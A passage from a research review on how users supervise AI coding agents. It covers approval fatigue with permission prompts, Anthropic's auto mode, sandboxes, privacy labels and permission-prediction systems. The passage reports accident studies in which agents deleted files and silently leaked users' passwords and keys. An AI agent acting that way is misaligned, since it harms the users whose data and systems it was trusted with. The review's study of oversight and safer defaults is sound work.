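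### How approval changes with experience

Usage logs don't rely on self-reports. The Decoder describes figures on Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

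Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still paying attention. But an interruption helps only if the user notices the problem in time, and it cannot retrieve a secret that has already left the machine.

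*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, also finds that users remain involved. They interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when they left all the code writing to the agent. These figures are better evidence of involvement than of safety, because objecting to work that looks wrong is a different skill from spotting a dangerous command.

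Anthropic explains the rise in automatic approval by users gradually coming to trust the agent. Its text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also raises the possibility that some users never wanted Claude Code's default at the time, which was to ask about every action, and took a while to change it. A third possibility is that people who dislike frequent prompts but leave them on give up on the tool early. Experienced users would then approve more automatically on average, even if no individual had changed their behavior.

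### Fatigue and convenience

Many users seem to have largely stopped using permission prompts as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval rate was 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure that Salerno and colleagues cite.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts, only slightly fewer than someone who approved them all without reading. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. They may have read plans more carefully than routine commands, or they may have found more to dislike in plans.

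Anthropic therefore measured how often people catch dangerous commands. An outside company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

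This decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but it could also reflect learning, since someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. A rest could help separate fatigue from learning, because it should restore a tired person's attention without changing what they have learned. It's also unclear whether the testers who saw many prompts were otherwise like those who saw few. In Yan's much shorter experiment, the people who answered the most prompts were the strictest.

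Even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful on their own machines.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work, so this comparison is weaker than the one with the testers, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts necessarily lead to more harm.

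Convenience differs from fatigue because people can choose it while fully alert. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that reviewing requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described approving everything when work was due in three hours. The use of full automatic approval in 20% of new users' sessions also fits convenience better than fatigue, although some of those users may have already tired of prompts in other tools.

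Accident reports give only a rough idea of how much risk automatic approval adds. It played a part in 28% of the 290 file-damage reports, while 25% of Claude Code sessions started with checks switched off. The similarity may be a coincidence rather than evidence that automatic approval adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 programs over two years and include weaknesses that had harmed nobody.

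### Earned confidence and sandboxes

A user who has watched an agent succeed many times has a better reason to relax than one who has only read a label. In the practitioner survey, 32% said they supervise less once an agent has proved reliable, which is consistent with the rise in automatic approval as users gain experience. The OpenClaw users who started checking again after a failure also fit this pattern, since confidence based on performance should fall when an agent performs worse.

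Such confidence is only as reliable as the feedback it is based on. Users usually notice when an agent breaks their code, but in about 8% of the file-damage cases where the study could establish what users knew, they never noticed the harm. These cases typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys. A user could therefore have hundreds of apparently successful sessions and learn almost nothing about the risk of such theft. Yue's experience also illustrates that success on an easy task is weak evidence that an agent can handle a larger one.

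Some people supervise less because a sandbox limits what the agent can damage. Three of the 18 interviewees said they pay less attention in a controlled environment. This can be reasonable, since an agent's mistake inside an isolated copy of a project may do no harm. It is not reasonable if the user also pays less attention to what the sandbox leaves exposed. In the file-damage study, some agents deleted files inside the permitted area and leaked credentials that the user had shared with the sandbox.

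Anthropic's August figures do not separate sandboxed sessions from the rest, so a session without approval prompts might belong to someone who has taken a large risk or to someone who has carefully isolated the agent. Automatic approval could also reflect either convenience or earned confidence. Distinguishing these cases would require data on what each agent could access and on each user's history of failures.

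### Whether a local or open-source label plays a part

Two interviewees described something close to a reassuring cue. One felt more in control of permissions and data with open-source tools than with Claude Code. The other was more comfortable when the company hosted the models on its own infrastructure. Both supervised lightly at times, the first by clicking through repeated prompts and the second by usually checking only the final result. Neither gave open source or company hosting as a reason to check less. The first connected the light supervision to familiarity, and the second said the outcome was what mattered.

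Claude Code's usage figures show that people approve a great deal automatically even when the model is closed and runs in the cloud. So people supervise agents lightly even without an "open source" or "local model" label. Such a label could still reduce supervision further, and OpenClaw's users would be the obvious people to study. The Reddit posts aren't enough to test this, because they don't record how often the same person checked an agent with and without those features. Many OpenClaw users also run commands without approval prompts because that is the default, so the absence of a prompt may not indicate how safe they feel.

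## Tests of ways to bring trust closer to the risk

Many people supervise agents lightly even without a reassuring label, so correcting the label alone might change little. A warning can also make people wary of everything, including an agent that is safe for the task. A good remedy widens the gap between how people treat safe cases and unsafe ones.

Suppose people approve 90% of an agent's safe requests and 60% of its unsafe ones (the figures here are invented). A frightening warning that lowers approval to 70% and 40% prevents some harm, but the gap is still 30 percentage points and people now refuse much more useful work. An explanation that lowers approval to 88% and 40% prevents just as much harm and widens the gap to 48 points. Lee and See would say it improved the resolution of people's trust. The fuller approval prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested had roughly this effect. Most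 other tests of remedies involved browsers, smart speakers and phones, and few included both safe and unsafe cases.

### Explaining what a feature leaves exposed

Private browsing is similar to local storage. A private window stops the browser from keeping a history, cookies and temporary files on the computer, but it hides very little from websites, employers or internet providers. *Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tested whether browsers' own explanations make this clear.

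Researchers asked 460 people in the United States to read one of 13 explanations of private mode in an imaginary browser called Onyx. Twelve used the real wording of browsers such as Chrome, Firefox and Safari. The other was a deliberately vague control, with only a promise to protect people's privacy and keep them safe. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations, and the researchers scored the 14 that had a clear right answer. Private mode makes a difference in five of those 14, so someone who thought it always helped would have scored 5, and someone who thought it did nothing would have scored 9.

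People who read the vague control text averaged 10.4. Only two of the real explanations led to significantly better scores: Chrome's desktop text at the time (11.1) and its previous version (11.3). This evidence is modest because the researchers compared 12 texts with the control and both results only just reached significance.

| Mistaken belief about private browsing | Share of people | Kind of error |
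|---|---|---|
| Google does not save searches made while logged in | 56.3% | Too much trust |
| Websites cannot estimate the user's location | 40.2% | Too much trust |
| An employer cannot track browsing on its network | 37.0% | Too much trust |
| It protects better against viruses | 27.1% | Too much trust |
| The government cannot track browsing | 22.6% | Too much trust |
| The internet provider cannot track browsing | 22.0% | Too much trust |
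| The browser keeps its list of downloaded files | 51.7% | Too little trust |
| Google can link searches made while logged out | 30.0% | Too little trust |

Because people made both kinds of error, a general warning about private browsing would have corrected some beliefs and made others worse.

The wording made a significant difference to people's beliefs in only five of the 20 situations, including tracking by employers, internet providers and governments. Firefox's desktop text said that an employer or internet provider could still see which pages a person visited. Its mobile text left this out and said that trackers would be blocked, and people who read it answered less accurately about all three kinds of tracking. None of the 13 texts mentioned location or online accounts, and beliefs about those did not vary significantly with the wording. An explanation seems to correct mistaken beliefs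 about the limits it names, but few others.

The most common mistake, made by 144 of those who thought Google would not save their searches, was to confuse the browser's history with Google's own records. Someone whose agent stores its transcripts on a laptop could similarly assume that the laptop holds the only copy. "Runs on your machine" would be less misleading if the next line named the company that receives the prompts. In Science News' *Private web browsing doesn't mean no one is watching*, the researchers advise browser makers to be more explicit and to avoid sweeping promises such as Opera's "your secrets are safe".

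Wu, Gupta and colleagues told participants to read the text carefully and let them reopen it. Ordinary users would probably learn less from it.

### Explanations that change how worried people are

*Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2023) surveyed 1,314 owners of voice assistants in the UK. Each person read about a fictional assistant that worked offline, used its maker's online services, or used both its maker's and other companies' online services. Everyone read a basic description of how it worked. Depending on their group, they also read about privacy (such as where recordings went), trust (such as the assistant mishearing commands or recording by accident), security, or some combination of these.

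Seymour and Such conclude that privacy explanations eased privacy concerns, while trust explanations raised trust concerns. People who read only the extra privacy details rated a privacy breach 0.66 points less likely on a seven-point scale than people who read only the extra trust details. The privacy group also had fewer doubts that the assistant would work as expected, by 0.81 points.

The conclusion about trust explanations has better support than the one about privacy explanations. Adding trust details to the privacy details raised doubts about the assistant's reliability by 0.84 points. But adding privacy details to the basic description, or to the details about trust or security, never significantly reduced concern compared with the same text without them. The privacy text may have seemed reassuring mainly because other groups read about failures and attacks.

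Participants thought an incident such as fraud or burglary was more likely with the maker's online services than offline, by 0.56 points, and more likely still with outside companies involved. The explanations did little to increase these differences, although a careful reader of the privacy details should have felt better about the offline assistant and worse about the one that could send card details to the wrong company. On seven of the eight main questions, the effect of an explanation did not depend significantly on which assistant it described, and on the eighth the difference was tiny. A combined score for anxiety about incidents did show some dependence.

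Seymour and Such suggest that simply seeing that someone had considered the privacy risks may have calmed people. If so, an honest account of the risks can itself act as a privacy cue, and a maker cannot assume that disclosing a danger will make users more careful.

People also didn't take in warnings about unfamiliar dangers. About a sixth of participants read that a malicious add-on might copy another add-on's name or collect data without permission, but no one mentioned this when explaining the assistant in their own words. OpenClaw's malicious skills pose a similar danger, so a single paragraph about them may not be enough.

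### Labels for connected devices

A label can present the same kinds of facts about every product, as a nutrition label does for food. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tested statements for such a label in January 2020 (*Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*). They asked 1,371 people in the United States to imagine buying a smart speaker or light bulb. Each person saw three statements, one at a time, and rated how each changed the risk.

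The table shows how much each statement raised the odds of a lower risk rating, compared with a statement that the device collected data to provide its functions.

| Statement on the label | Odds of a lower risk rating |
|---|---|
| The cloud retains no data | 51 times higher |
| The maker shares data with nobody | 51 times higher |
| Access requires multi-factor authentication | 46 times higher |
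| The user controls storage on the device | 29 times higher |
| The cloud stores no data | 22 times higher |
| Security updates are automatic | 10 times higher |
| The maker has internal and external security audits | 3 times higher |

Keeping data out of the cloud reassured people more than automatic updates or audits did. This is good evidence that a cue much like "local" can lower perceived risk. The researchers did not measure how much each feature reduced the actual risk, so the result does not show that people overreacted. Still, people may be giving too much weight to where data are stored, because a device that never receives updates can stay open to attack for years. The statement about control over storage was also one of the two that people most often misunderstood, and 21% chose a wrong answer to a simple question about what it meant.

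For most features, people could tell good practice from bad. For example, 89% thought multi-factor authentication reduced the risk, and 97% thought having no access control increased it. They had much more trouble judging the time a maker takes to fix security flaws. Emami-Naeini and colleagues expected an average of one month to reassure people, because an industry guideline allowed that long for the most severe flaws. But 78% thought it increased the risk, compared with 91% for six months. Of the 122 people who saw the one-month figure, 68 said they could not judge whether a month was short or long.

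Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the one the researchers intended. Eight of the 253 who saw either repair time thought that a device needing patches must be insecure. Five of 125 took "no security updates" to mean that the device was so secure it needed none. OpenClaw's frequent releases could also suggest either careful maintenance or poor quality. Comparing such figures with those of similar products would help people judge them.

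The statements changed perceived risk more than they changed willingness to buy, partly because people also cared about price and features. A label that corrects people's beliefs may therefore have less effect on what they do than on what they believe.

### Showing people the consequences

A permission request lists the data an app wants, such as photos, but seldom says what someone could learn from them. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) showed 465 people in the United States what language models could infer from data on their own phones. An app sent ten photos, the phone's current location, and entries from the contacts and calendar to language models on a university's servers. The models returned five guesses about each person. For one participant, a guess correctly stated that they had attention deficit hyperactivity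 disorder and named the medicine they took. Participants rated 49% of the guesses as accurate and another 17% as somewhat accurate.

Before and after the demonstration, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to each of four kinds of data. Comfort fell for all four, most for photos and least for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. The decline was largest among people who received accurate guesses that made them uncomfortable, so they seem to have responded partly to what the guesses revealed about them. In response to a final open question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, although the researchers did not check whether anyone did.

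This experiment cannot show whether participants became more discerning, because they rated the same kind of recipient both times. The demonstration may have made them less willing to share photos with any app, even one that never sends them anywhere. The experiment also had no comparison group, and Radway and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers.

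Of the data types, location appeared most often in the models' explanations of their guesses (36%) and photos least often (15%), yet comfort fell most for photos. People may have reacted to how vivid photos are, and they may also have reasoned correctly that a real app could search thousands of photos, while this one had only ten.

Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, come closer to testing discernment because they varied what people learned. They showed 132 owners of smart speakers, televisions or cameras a made-up report, presented as an analysis of their own device's internet traffic. One version showed the device sending 90 kilobytes to advertising-related addresses, and the other showed 1.2 megabytes, about 13 times as much.

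| Response to the report | Low advertising traffic | High advertising traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with expectations | 38 of 65 | 39 of 65 |
| Included in these: less sharing than expected | 16 | 4 |
| Inconsistent with expectations, or distrustful | 7 of 65 | 12 of 65 |

Overall, people were about equally likely to say that the report matched their expectations, whichever report they saw. Their explanations distinguished somewhat better between the two, since more people in the low-traffic group were pleasantly surprised. People could also expect practices that they did not find acceptable. One participant had expected the practices because "all smart devices are using and abusing our data".

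People who trusted their device more beforehand were more likely to say that the report confirmed their trust. Each person saw a randomly assigned report, so this cannot be because better devices got better reports. The more trusting people probably interpreted the same evidence more favourably, although the similar wording of the questions before and after may explain some of the link. A confident OpenClaw user could similarly read a log of the agent's activity as proof that all is well.

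The experiment is only partly comparable with the phone study. Khatun and colleagues varied the amount of traffic but asked participants whether their expectations had been met, so they did not directly test the effect of confirming or contradicting an expectation. They also ran a field study with real traffic reports, but only 35 of its 152 participants finished.

### Predicting what a user would allow

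Another approach is to spare users most of the decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that agents need too much data for people to approve each piece. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task did not need.

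Nearly all participants (97%) shared too much at least once, and fewer than one in five made appropriate choices for at least 90% of the data. Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they thought the task required it, and about 38% of the time when they recognized that it didn't. Some of the unneeded data they shared was harmless, such as the name of a workspace in the chat program Slack.

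The researchers then built a system to predict each person's choices. It gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, their background, and recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. On the 25.9% of decisions where it was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%.

A program that always granted access would have been right 69.3% of the time, because people had allowed access in that share of the test decisions. Without a person's earlier decisions, the system was right slightly less often, at 66.9%. With them, it did much better, but it still granted access in about 15% of the cases where the person had refused. The test covered only answers of "always" or "never". It left out people who wanted the assistant to ask again next time, and they may be harder to predict.

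Predicting a user's permission decisions perfectly would not make a system safe, because users may grant requests that the task does not need. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 100 requests, of which 80 are necessary. The user grants 72 of the necessary requests and 15 of the unnecessary ones. A system that copies the user's decisions is 100% accurate but releases 15 pieces of unnecessary data. A second system follows all the user's refusals and also blocks every unnecessary request. Its decisions differ from the user's 15 times, so it is only 85% accurate, but it releases no unnecessary data.

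A prediction system can also preserve the effect of a misleading cue. If the word "local" has led someone to approve too much, the system will learn to do the same with requests they never see. Anthropic's auto mode instead checks whether an action looks dangerous.

Learning people's preferences is still useful where they reasonably disagree. Participants were almost evenly split over sharing account credentials and employment details, so no single rule would suit them all. An agent could first rule out data the task does not need, then predict whether the user would want to share the rest. When the prediction is uncertain, it could ask the user, as Wu, Yang and colleagues recommend. Ordinary code would still have to enforce the decision.

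### Better-informed users or safer defaults

Explanations, labels and demonstrations are meant to bring people's trust into line with the risk. Safer defaults can also close the gap between trust and risk, by reducing the risk. If OpenClaw turned its sandbox on by default, a user who wrongly believed that self-hosting made the agent safe in general would be less mistaken, even if they learned nothing new about the risk.

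The argument for safer defaults is that they protect people who don't read explanations. Participants in the browser study were told to read the explanation, but they still learned no more from most of the texts than from a vague promise. Agents require more attention than browsers, because a user may face dozens of decisions in a session. Asking people to set their own rules did not solve this problem in Yan's experiment. With a default such as a filesystem that lets users undo changes, they need less judgement in advance.

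But a default can be a poor fit for a user's needs. Many owners would probably loosen OpenClaw's strictest setup, and someone who turns off a sandbox for one task may forget to turn it back on. Some people also resent losing a choice. In the label study, 19 of the 128 people who saw the statement about automatic updates were put off because they wanted to control updates themselves. People who choose a self-hosted agent to be in charge may feel this more strongly. A safe default could even become another reassuring cue that leads people to grant wider access or to expect the same protection from a product that lacks it.

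The case for informing users is that some decisions depend on things only they know. A developer cannot decide for everyone whether help with an insurance claim is worth letting a model company read their medical letters. Users who understand where their data goes can make that choice themselves and apply the same knowledge to other agents. Good information also lets them relax a restriction when they have a sound reason to.

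None of these studies compared a safer default with a better explanation. Until one does, it makes sense to choose between them based on how much people's wishes differ. Hardly anyone wants strangers to give their agent orders, so blocking strangers by default takes away little that users want. People differ much more over which companies may see their letters, and a clear statement of who receives the text would help them decide.
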